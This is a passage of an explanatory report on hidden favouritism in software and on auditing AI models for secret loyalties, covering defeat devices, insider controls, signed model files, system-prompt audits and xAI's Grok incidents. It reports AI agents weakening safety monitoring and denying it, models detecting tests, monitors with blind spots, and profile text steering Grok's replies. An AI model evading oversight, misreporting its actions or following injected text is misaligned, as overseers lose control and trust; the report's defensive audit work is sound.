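The favoured party was Volkswagen itself, which sold cars it could not legally have certified. The EPA's first notice, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015. The agency later found similar software in larger Audi, Volkswagen and Porsche models.

A certification test could not have exposed the software unless the testers departed from their procedure. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on the road as well as in the laboratory. On the road, the Volkswagens far exceeded the limit while the BMW mostly stayed within it, so the researchers could not attribute the excess to driving conditions that would affect any diesel.

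The researchers had found a discrepancy but did not yet know the cause. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, kept investigating, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015 after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The admission came more than a year after the university's measurements. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and courts there and in Germany have convicted several managers.

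The EPA also told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Auditors of AI systems have a similar problem, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

### Twitter's label for Elon Musk

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter published much of the code that chose which posts to show its users. Readers quickly found a label called "author_is_elon", next to others for Democrats, Republicans and "power users", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers, jeers, confusion* (2023). A label naming the owner is the kind of thing a reviewer looking for a hidden exception would hope to find, though this one may have been innocent.

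Twitter said that it used the labels to collect statistics. Before changing its software, the company would test the change on some users and compare them with others, and the labels helped it check that the change did not hurt one group more than another. Fast Gamers' *Twitter posts the code it claims determines which tweets people see* (2023) noted that the names of the surrounding code, such as "DDGStatsElonFeature", fit this explanation, though the published code might not be enough to confirm it.

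A researcher at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics read the code and reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that it sent a set of measurements about Musk's own experience on Twitter to the system that ran these experiments. The only known use of the label was measurement. Gregor Wiedemann, commenting for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, later said that earlier versions had "directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts", which is a stronger claim than the other readings of the code support.

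Still, measuring one person's results can lead to favouritism. If engineers dropped every change that reduced Musk's audience, the system would gradually come to favour him, even if no line of code raised his posts. Nothing public shows whether they did this, and an auditor would need records of which changes Twitter abandoned and why to find out. There was reason to ask, because journalists had reported in February 2023 that engineers boosted Musk's posts after he complained about their reach, though the label neither confirms nor refutes that report.

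Musk said he had not known about the labels. He also tweeted about having his own removed, according to a reader's comment on Tsai's *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023). It is not clear when Twitter added his label.

### The seven cases compared

The table puts these four cases next to the three from finance.

| Case | Who benefited | Where the exception sat and when it took effect | How long it lasted | What missed it | What found it |
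|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | Alameda | Code and account settings, whenever Alameda's accounts traded or withdrew | 2019 to November 2022 | Financial audits | LedgerX staff reading the code; the public learned after a leaked balance sheet |
| Barclays | Some aggressive traders, including its own trading desk | Customer ratings that staff changed by hand, whenever those customers traded | At times after December 2011 | The bank's own policing of the pool | Former employees |
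| UBS | Customers who knew about an order type | Code open to anyone who sent the right codes, which UBS gave only to some | June 2010 to March 2011 | Nothing known | SEC examiners |
| Lottery | Tipton, his relatives and friends | A file in the number generators, on three dates if other conditions held | 2005 to at least 2011 | Outside verification, security audits, an FBI inquiry | A suspicious prize claim, then examination of stored machines |
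| UltimateBet | Hamilton and associates | Game software, when a favoured account was playing | June 2003 to December 2007 | The regulator and the site's buyer | Players studying hand histories |
| Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Engine software, in all driving that did not look like the test | Model years 2009 to 2015, later for some models | Certification tests | Measurements on the road |
| Twitter | Nobody, as far as is known | A label in code that collected statistics, when Musk was the author | Unknown, until spring 2023 | Not applicable | Publication of the code |

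The lottery machines and the Volkswagens were both officially approved against a written specification, but certification did not reveal the exception in either case. The lottery's laboratory examined the wrong file, and a reliable comparison between the approved file and the installed one would have revealed the mistake. The EPA tested the right cars, but in a way that their software could recognise, so it needed less predictable tests. Official checks did work at UBS, where SEC examiners had a specific pricing rule to check against.

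Outsiders exposed both UltimateBet and Volkswagen because they could measure relevant results in real use and had a good idea of what normal results looked like. Customers of FTX and Barclays could not make this comparison because they could not see how the favoured accounts were treated. The lottery results were public, but a few rigged draws could not have stood out among hundreds of honest ones. Checking whether winners were relatives or friends of the staff might have worked better.

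Senior people ordered or protected the exception in at least three of the seven cases. Regulators say that Bankman-Fried directed the work at FTX and that the head of UBS's dark pool withheld information about the order type. Courts have convicted managers at Volkswagen. Tipton seems to have acted without his employer's knowledge, but his job unusually included writing the software, installing it and helping to secure it. For Barclays and UltimateBet, the evidence is less clear about how senior the people who knew were.

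People offered an innocent explanation in at least four cases. Bankman-Fried's defence cited market-making, Tipton cited curiosity and a loophole, Volkswagen cited technical problems, and Twitter cited statistics. Twitter's explanation has held up best, because other people could read the code and see that it matched. Volkswagen's failed when regulators kept measuring emissions. An explanation is therefore worth recording as a claim to test, and the auditor should ask what else would be true if it were correct.

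### What discovered cases cannot show

Somebody found the exceptions in all seven cases. Nobody knows how many similar exceptions are still in use or disappeared when a company replaced its software, so these cases cannot show how common hidden exceptions are or what fraction of them are found. Because the cases illustrate different routes to discovery, they also cannot show which route finds the most exceptions.

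The lottery case suggests what might be missing from the known cases. Investigators tied only one of the four altered Wisconsin draws to a payout. Rhodes had the winning numbers for another, in December 2010, but lost his nerve and did not play all of them. Nobody collected on that draw, and nobody noticed that the software had rigged it. If Tipton had thrown away the Iowa ticket that same winter, investigators might never have looked at the Wisconsin machines.

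The discovered cases probably also differ from the undiscovered ones. Exceptions that cost somebody a lot of money or left records are easier to find and prove. A small favour that harmed nobody in particular is unlikely to end up in a court file. The average exception may therefore be smaller than the discovered ones, and it may last for a shorter or longer time.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

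In the lottery case, analysts found a file, read the three conditions in it and listed every Wisconsin draw it had affected. The conditions that trigger a learned behaviour are not written out in code that analysts can read. Rerunning a saved model on an old request may show what it did with that request, but not which other requests would have triggered the same behaviour.

Twitter's code release left out the models that ranked posts and the data on users' past behaviour that they had learned from, as the Knight First Amendment Institute explained in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Readers could find Musk's name in the ordinary code, but if the models had learned to favour him, there might have been no such label to find.

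The methods that relied on results carry over better to AI systems. The poker players and the West Virginia researchers did not need to read any software, and a tester could similarly compare how an AI system treats different parties. But the players and researchers could measure money won and gas emitted, and they knew roughly what an honest game or a compliant car should produce. When a model gives one company slightly warmer advice, there is no such number to measure, so the tester first has to decide what would count as a favour.

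## Controlling and recording who can change a model's behaviour

It is hard to judge whether a model's advice to one company is slightly too warm, but it is easier if only a few people could have changed that advice and there are good records of what each of them did. Eddie Tipton could rig lottery draws because he wrote the lottery's software, installed it and helped to secure it. An AI laboratory can avoid giving anyone that combination of jobs. Banerjee and Aarne describe four defences, all of which they consider underdeveloped. They put controls of this kind first, before auditing the training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use.

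The laboratory first lists every route by which someone could change the model's behaviour and names the people with access to each. It then requires a second person to approve changes and keeps logs that the person making a change cannot edit. Finally, it signs each saved version of the model so that it can check the signature at deployment.

### The routes and the people who can use them

The list of who or what can change a model's behaviour starts with the layers of the deployed system, from the weights to the routing. It should also include anything that shapes the model indirectly during training, such as the software that filters the training data and the software that scores the model's answers. If the laboratory trains on users' ratings, the list should include its customers too.

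For the bank's loan assistant, part of the list might look like this:

| Route | Who can change it | Who approves changes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data and runs | Four training engineers at the laboratory | An engineer from another team | Dataset, training log, new weights |
| Model file on the servers | Two deployment engineers at the laboratory | The evaluation team | Signature of the approved version |
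| System prompt | Three product staff at the bank | The bank's credit-risk team | Edit history |
| Notes on customers | 60 branch managers | Nobody | Edit history |
| Permission to approve loans | Two IT administrators at the bank | The bank's credit-risk team | Access-control log |

The most useful entry here is "Nobody", because it shows the bank that 60 people can influence loan decisions without anyone checking.

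The list of who can change a model's behaviour should come from the access-control systems rather than from managers, who tend to forget contractors who have left and accounts used by automated programs. It should include administrators who can give themselves access, even if they have not done so.

An access list stops insiders who have no reason to access the model, such as a former contractor whose account nobody closed, but it doesn't stop engineers who need access to do their jobs. Narrowing access also slows work down and can cause other problems. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting work on data filters between teams so that no single insider understands the whole process, but they accept that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who still see everything.

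### A second, independent approver

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a training dataset, update to a data filter or release of a new model. Before a release, they want someone independent to confirm that the model going live is the approved one. They also want a record of who approved it, what tests it went through and how the company intends it to behave. Without a statement of intended behaviour, an investigator has no stated rule to compare an exception with.

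Requiring a second person to approve each change stops an insider who acts alone, as long as the system blocks unapproved changes. At xAI, someone was able to change Grok's system prompt without going through the company's review. Approval does not stop two insiders who cooperate, and it does little if the approver cannot tell what a change will do. For example, an engineer who approves a dataset of 40,000 examples has probably not read them.

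The approver also has to be independent in practice. At FTX, Alameda would still have had its privileges even if Gary Wang and Nishad Singh had approved each other's code, because both worked for Sam Bankman-Fried. A better approver has a different manager from the person making the change and no stake in releasing the model on time.

The main drawback is that review takes up skilled people's time. If a laboratory makes 200 relevant changes a week and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 100 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs. Busy reviewers will be tempted to approve changes without reading them. Many companies would therefore want to keep the strict rule for models that customers use and apply a lighter one to experiments. This is reasonable, though it leaves the experiments more exposed.

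### Logs that the person making the change cannot edit

An insider who can change a model and also edit the log can remove the evidence. The log therefore has to be on a system that the training and deployment staff do not administer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest write-once storage, which accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones.

Another safeguard is a tamper-evident log, which reveals edits rather than preventing them. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the entry before it. A cryptographic hash is a kind of checksum that is very hard to forge, and even a tiny change to the input produces a completely different hash. Under SHA-256, a common type, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone rewrites entry 50, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 51. Correcting that copy changes entry 51's own hash, which then fails to match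 the copy in entry 52, and so on to the end of the log. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every entry, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside, such as its auditor.

Logs deter insiders who would act only if nobody could trace the change to them, and they let an investigator work out when an exception began. But logs alone don't block a change, and the entry for a harmful one may look routine. For example, "fine-tuning run 212, dataset version 7" is accurate whether or not the dataset favours a haulage company.

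A complete record of training would be very expensive. Banerjee and Aarne describe an ideal version that saves the weights, training examples, random seeds and several other things at every step, and they expect it to create major storage problems. One copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. A laboratory will more likely save a version of the model every so often, along with the data and code.

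That leaves gaps between the saved versions, and an auditor cannot easily fill them by repeating the training. Two runs with the same data and settings usually produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that others can reproduce exactly.

### Signed versions and a swap before release

Suppose the laboratory has fine-tuned a model for the bank. On Monday the laboratory's evaluation team tests the model, finds no favouritism and approves it for release on Thursday. On Tuesday a deployment engineer replaces the model file with another of the same name and size, containing a fine-tuned model that favours the haulage company. The evaluation report is still accurate about the model the team tested, but the bank will receive the replacement.

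Comparing hashes can reveal whether someone has swapped a model file after it was tested. For example, on Monday the evaluation team computes the SHA-256 hash of the file it has just tested and gets a 64-character string beginning 7c41. On Thursday the server computes the hash of the file it is about to load and gets one beginning e90b. The different hashes show that the files are different, so the server refuses to load the new one and alerts the evaluation team. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so two different files will not match by accident. Deliberately constructing a second file with the same hash is also impractical.

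The comparison would show no mismatch if an engineer replaced both the file and the recorded hash from Monday. The evaluation team therefore signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the team holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the team signed the hash and that it has not changed since. The signature adds very little if the deployment engineers can also use the private key.

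Who runs the check also matters, as the switched files in Wisconsin's lottery machines showed. Banerjee and Aarne want the hardware to enforce the check and companies to repeat it periodically while the model is in use. Proving to outsiders which model is running is harder.

Hashing a 2-terabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes. Managing the keys and handling legitimate changes to the file take more effort. Laboratories often compress a model before they release it, which changes the hash, so the evaluation team has to test and sign the compressed version as well. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

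Suppose instead that nobody swapped anything on Tuesday, but a training engineer had slipped examples favouring the haulage company into the fine-tuning data the week before. The evaluation team does not test the company's borderline applications, so it approves the model and signs it. On Thursday the hash matches, and the server loads the approved model with the exception in it.

A hash of a model's weights depends only on the numbers in the file, not on how the model behaves. The same weights can behave differently under a new system prompt, so the laboratory should also sign the prompt, the filters and the routing rules.

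### The intern at ByteDance

In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, accused an intern of interfering with its model training. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) describes an internal memo about the incident. According to the memo, the intern was unhappy with how the company allocated resources and tampered with code in June and July, significantly disrupting a research project. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much.

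These are the company's allegations, not a court's findings. The evidence is weaker still for claims on Chinese social media that the sabotage involved 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) also reports the company's position that official projects were unaffected. ByteDance had reasons to play down the damage, but its claim for 8 million yuan is more consistent with its account than with the rumours.

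If the allegations are true, a temporary employee with a grievance could change code that colleagues relied on for training. Requiring a second person to approve changes would have made that harder. Some of the posts alleged that the intern also attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing. Nobody has confirmed this, but Tipton sat in on security audits too, so investigators should be careful about who attends their meetings.

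The alleged conduct was sabotage, which makes a training run go wrong and so gives the people running it a reason to look for the cause. A hidden exception for the haulage company would leave the run looking normal, so nobody would have that reason to investigate.

### What guidance and EU rules ask for

Most security guidance for AI companies focuses on theft. Banerjee and Aarne point to a RAND report that sets out how to stop people stealing model weights, but found no equivalent for stopping people from secretly altering a model. A company could follow the guidance on theft carefully and still let one trusted engineer retrain a model unsupervised.

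They propose that NIST, the American standards agency, write voluntary standards covering both problems. The lowest of three levels would protect against insiders and criminal groups with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The highest would protect against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. At the lowest level, they give disgruntled employees as the example of insiders, a description that does not really fit a chief executive.

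The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection, but it does not list controls on insiders. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, includes insiders among the threats that signatories must protect against. It also calls for background checks on staff who could read or change unreleased model weights. Such a check might find ties to a foreign state, but it would have missed the ByteDance intern's alleged grievance, which arose on the job.

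American criminal law may not deter every insider either. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

### Executives

All these controls depend on someone being able to refuse, and an executive who can override the controls may be tempted to do so. Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation will be greatest after a sudden jump in what AI can do, when a company has a very powerful model but its governance has not caught up. An executive could then use a secretly loyal model to influence public debate and policy, or run AI agents for personal ends.

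Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. These cases show that senior people sometimes commit large frauds and hide them for years, but none involved a model with a secret loyalty, so they are weak evidence of how likely one is. Banerjee and Aarne also observe that news networks and social media companies already enforce editorial policies, which can be hard to tell apart from enforced loyalty. As with other special treatment, the important difference is whether the company discloses the policy.

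A company can adapt the five steps to its own leaders. It can remove executives' access to training data and model files, which they rarely need to edit themselves. It may want to keep an emergency override in case a deployed model starts giving dangerous answers at night, but each use should automatically send a log entry to someone the executives cannot dismiss, such as an independent director. The company can also divide control of the signing key between two departments with different heads, and protect the jobs of approvers who object.

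These measures somewhat slow the response to an emergency, and a director without technical knowledge may not understand an entry. They are also weaker if the executive can replace the directors. Bankman-Fried owned most of FTX, so a rule that depended on his board would probably not have lasted long.

Bankman-Fried needed engineers to carry out his orders, and they later testified against him, but an executive who can give the same orders to AI agents may not need any.

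### When AI agents write and check the code

Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, according to its *When AI builds itself*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research study by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general request while people supervised and approved the result.

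AI systems also do most of the checking. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read 0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues put the share that reaches human reviewers at 0.001 to 0.01 per cent for OpenAI's internal coding agents.

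Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and the two companies count differently. Both sets of figures measure safety reviews of what agents did, so they do not show how often an engineer reads code before accepting it. A low review rate would be acceptable if the monitors reliably picked the right 50 transcripts. But monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and the human review stage is largely untested. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated this stage, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

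People may also approve whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result is worrying for anyone relying on human sign-off to catch favouritism.

The access list also has to cover AI agents. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat agents as insiders, because agents have authorised access and can do harm with it, deliberately or by mistake. They found that most of the American government's insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on those rules may not cover agents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI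 reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

Each AI agent should have its own account, with no more access than its task requires. If it works through an engineer's account, the log will show its changes as the engineer's, and an investigator will not know which of them made a given change. The log should also record who gave the agent its instructions, since an insider could have told it to add a hidden exception.

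Two-person approval needs a stricter definition. If an engineer has one agent write a change and another approve it, only one person has been involved. Two copies of the same model are not independent, because a hidden loyalty in one would also be in the other. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government users buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A laboratory could also have a rival's model check its work, though it would have to show that model its code. A human approver who answers to someone else still seems necessary for releases and changes to training data.

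Pistillo and colleagues propose testing a company's reviewers by planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security tests its screeners in this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. To test for hidden exceptions, a laboratory could submit a change that favours an invented company and see whether anyone stops it before release. The results will probably overstate somewhat how much reviewers normally catch, because reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention.

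The company should also measure how long reviewers take. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. A rush of flags would cause longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, although a company could presumably add reviewers in an emergency. A change that favours one party could be in use before anyone reads the relevant flag, so changes to a deployed model should wait for approval.

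## Checking system prompts, settings and tool permissions

Approval rules and logs cover changes that people make through the proper channels. An auditor has to inspect the live system to find out whether someone bypassed those channels or an approver let an exception through. The system prompt is a good place to start because it is in plain English.

The auditor obtains the text that the software sends to the model, compares it with the approved version, searches it for the names of people and organisations, and asks for a written reason for each name.

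### Comparing the live prompt with the approved one

Reviewers should check the prompt text as it exists on the server just before it enters the model. The file that programmers edit may be only a template, with blanks that the software fills in and passages that it includes only for some requests. For example, xAI writes the prompts for its chatbot Grok in a template language called Jinja, according to the company's GitHub page. Someone who reads only the template may not know which passages went into a particular customer's requests.

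Suppose the bank's auditor collects all 30,000 requests that the loan assistant handled in March, strips out the parts that ought to vary, such as the applicant's figures, and groups the rest by wording. This leaves three versions. The approved prompt appears in 24,600 requests, and a shorter version approved for the mobile app appears in 5,359. The other 41 requests all concern the haulage company and contain an extra sentence, "Take long relationships into account". A random sample of 100 requests would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of including any of them, so it is worth collecting every request.

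A search for names would have missed the extra sentence because it contains none. However, the comparison misses anything already in the approved version. If the bank's credit-risk team had approved a line telling the assistant to pass the haulage company at 55 per cent, all 30,000 requests would match an approved version, and only the name search would find the exception. The search terms should include subsidiaries, account numbers, email domains and nicknames, because insiders don't always use a party's proper name, as FTX's "Korean" account for Alameda's debt showed.

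Most of the names in a system prompt will be there for good reasons. For example, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions a line in Claude's prompt stating that Donald Trump is president. Anthropic added it because the model's training data ended in October 2024, before the election.

When a system prompt names the company that wrote it, a hidden exception is harder to rule out. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 under export controls, days after the model's release. In August, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted a passage about this from the prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has an interest in how Claude describes the dispute, but there is a good reason for the passage, since the events happened after the model's training data ended. The passage tells Claude to confirm the events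 and give a fair account of them, and to suggest Anthropic's site for later news if it can't search. An auditor might reasonably ask whether Claude should suggest a government source as well.

A written reason for a line is useful if it includes who asked for the line, what problem it solves and when the company can remove it. The auditor can then judge whether the wording goes further than the reason requires, as Alameda's privileges went further than market-making required.

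### Why a published prompt may differ from the one in use

Outsiders usually can't collect requests from a company's servers, so they depend on what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of nine AI companies, found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps but not its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. They also leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, which the model also reads.

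Regulators may see more, because signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to include the system prompt in a report on each of their most capable models.

A published prompt can also be out of date. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI partly blamed a passage in the prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company updated that record by hand, and Willison suggested automating the update whenever a new prompt went live. This would prevent honest mistakes, but outsiders would still have to trust that the company had connected the public record to the real system.

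A published prompt may not apply to all of a product's replies. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported that Musk planned to have xAI's Grok Bot use other companies' models. Users might then learn very little from Grok's prompt about an answer that came from Claude.

People often try to get around these problems by asking the model for its prompt. Grok 4 would repeat its prompt on request, but an anonymous user reported that a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, refused. This looked like concealment until another user suggested that the website was failing to display part of the text. Willison also raised the possibility that the text users did get from Grok 4 Heavy was the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model had found by searching the web. A model's account of its instructions is a useful lead, but an auditor needs the server's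 record to confirm it.

### Instructions outside the system prompt

A model may receive more than the prompt that an operator writes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that xAI's published files included "injected prefix prompts", text that xAI adds for customers who use Grok through its API. If the bank rented a model with a prefix like this, it could check every word of its own prompt and still not know what the laboratory had added. The bank could ask for a contract that requires the laboratory to disclose the prefix and give notice of any change.

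The choice of model, the safety filter thresholds and the list of documents the assistant may search also change the outcome, although they contain no instructions. The auditor should record these settings for each request along with the text.

Retrieved text can also act as an instruction. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026, X users found that text in their own profiles could steer Grok's public replies, and they got it to post offensive messages. An auditor who read only xAI's system prompt would have missed this risk. At the bank, the equivalent text is in the customer notes, which 60 branch managers can edit without approval. The auditor should therefore search the retrieved passages for anything that reads like an order to the assistant, such as "approve" or "do not refer", and check which customers those notes concern.

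### February 2025: an instruction that protected Musk and Trump

Three incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show what these checks can catch. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in its own app and on X, which Musk also owns.

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users reported that the model was calling Elon Musk a leading source of misinformation. Someone at xAI then added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok could still search the web, but it was supposed to discard one kind of criticism of two named people.

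Users noticed the new line because they could read the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that several people pointed it out on X. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the change and said the company reversed it as soon as people complained. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both the first reports and his confirmation to 23 February. Nobody seems to have published exactly how long the instruction was in place, though news reports call it brief.

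Babuschkin blamed "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. He also said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, while The Decoder reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. Both may be true, but they suggest different remedies. xAI needed a rule requiring review if it had none, or a better reviewer if someone reviewed the change and missed the problem. The review record would show which happened, but xAI did not publish one.

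The company does not seem to have promised any new controls at this point. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should" because users could see the prompt and object. He was partly right, since this openness did lead to a quick correction. But the prompt also told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok accidentally including it in answers. Searching the prompt for names before release would have found the instruction without relying on users. If the company had required a written reason for the change, "they thought it would help" would have been a poor one.

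By 13 April, Grok's answers about Musk had changed again. The Decoder found that both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and were instead answering that the question was hard to settle. It took the consistency of the new answers as a sign that xAI had changed them on purpose. That is plausible, but an update made for another reason could have had the same effect, and the new answer is not obviously wrong. Outsiders could not check dated versions of the prompt because xAI did not start publishing them until May.

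### May 2025: replies about "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For several hours, Grok brought up the discredited claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, even when nobody had asked about it. One user asked for the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the claim. Another asked where a photograph was taken. Grok replied that it couldn't tell, then discussed farm attacks in South Africa and recommended "voices like Musk", according to The Daily Beast. The Daily Beast also reports that NBC News counted more than 20 such posts.

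Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so out of place, and some asked Grok why it was doing this. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". This turned out to be roughly right, but Platformer warned at the time that chatbots often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

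404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) also says that the episode lasted a few hours. Someone then deleted many of the replies, and most were gone by that afternoon, so the public evidence is largely other people's screenshots. Removing offensive posts is understandable, but a company should keep private copies so that investigators can check which questions set off the behaviour.

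xAI did not explain until late the next day. It said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy, and had circumvented its code review. It did not give the wording of the change or name the person responsible. The Decoder reported that xAI restored the earlier prompt.

Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often shared similar claims, and the American government had just granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans. Neither fact shows who made the change or why. The instruction is only loosely a hidden exception, because it promoted an opinion rather than giving a particular party better treatment. But an insider quietly changed what a deployed model told people, which is also how a hidden exception might come about.

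A search for names might well have missed the change to Grok's prompt, because the instruction that Grok described concerned a subject and did not mention a person. A comparison with the approved prompt would have caught it, since by xAI's account nobody had approved the change. A program that made this comparison every ten minutes could have alerted someone by about 3:25 a.m., before most Americans were awake. Such a program would matter more if the instruction were subtler, because users might not notice anything odd in the replies.

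### What became of xAI's promises

In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Outsiders can check only the first of these promises. According to IT-Online, xAI said that the public would be able to review and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

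By November 2025, xAI's GitHub collection of system prompts included those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, for the version of Grok that replies on X and for a feature that explains posts, as well as the API prefixes. The collection was never quite complete. In July 2025, for example, a passage was missing from it.

The company then stopped updating the prompt collection. In September 2026, its GitHub page showed the last change as 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gives December 2025, but GitHub records dates automatically, so November is probably right. The company was still updating six other collections on GitHub, three in August 2026 and three in September.

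xAI very likely changed at least one prompt in those ten months. In August 2026 it announced a series of new services running Grok 4.6, a model that did not exist when xAI last updated the collection. A partial exception came in July 2026, when the company published the code of its programming agent, Grok Build, including the agent's system prompt, as Willison noted. For its main chatbot, however, xAI kept the promise for about six months, with at least one gap, and had apparently dropped it by September 2026.

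This doesn't show that xAI was hiding an exception, since most of its competitors have never published a prompt. But a company's promise to be open is weak evidence about its current system unless somebody regularly checks the date of the last update.

### July 2025: Grok looked up Musk's views without being told to

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a contested question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", searched X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and answered "Israel".

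When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also looked up Musk's views on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but did not look up his views when asked for the best kind of mango. The activation condition was roughly a request for Grok's own opinion on a political subject, and even then Grok did not always search for Musk's views.

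Grok's system prompt did not explain why the model looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. Willison obtained the prompt by asking Grok for it. It included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that Grok turned to Musk because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

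The company gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but knew it was xAI's product, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to "align itself with the company". On this account, the model ran the searches without being instructed to. The evidence fits, especially since a written instruction to consult Musk's views should have produced more consistent results. But it is not conclusive, because xAI was using some unpublished prompt text that month.

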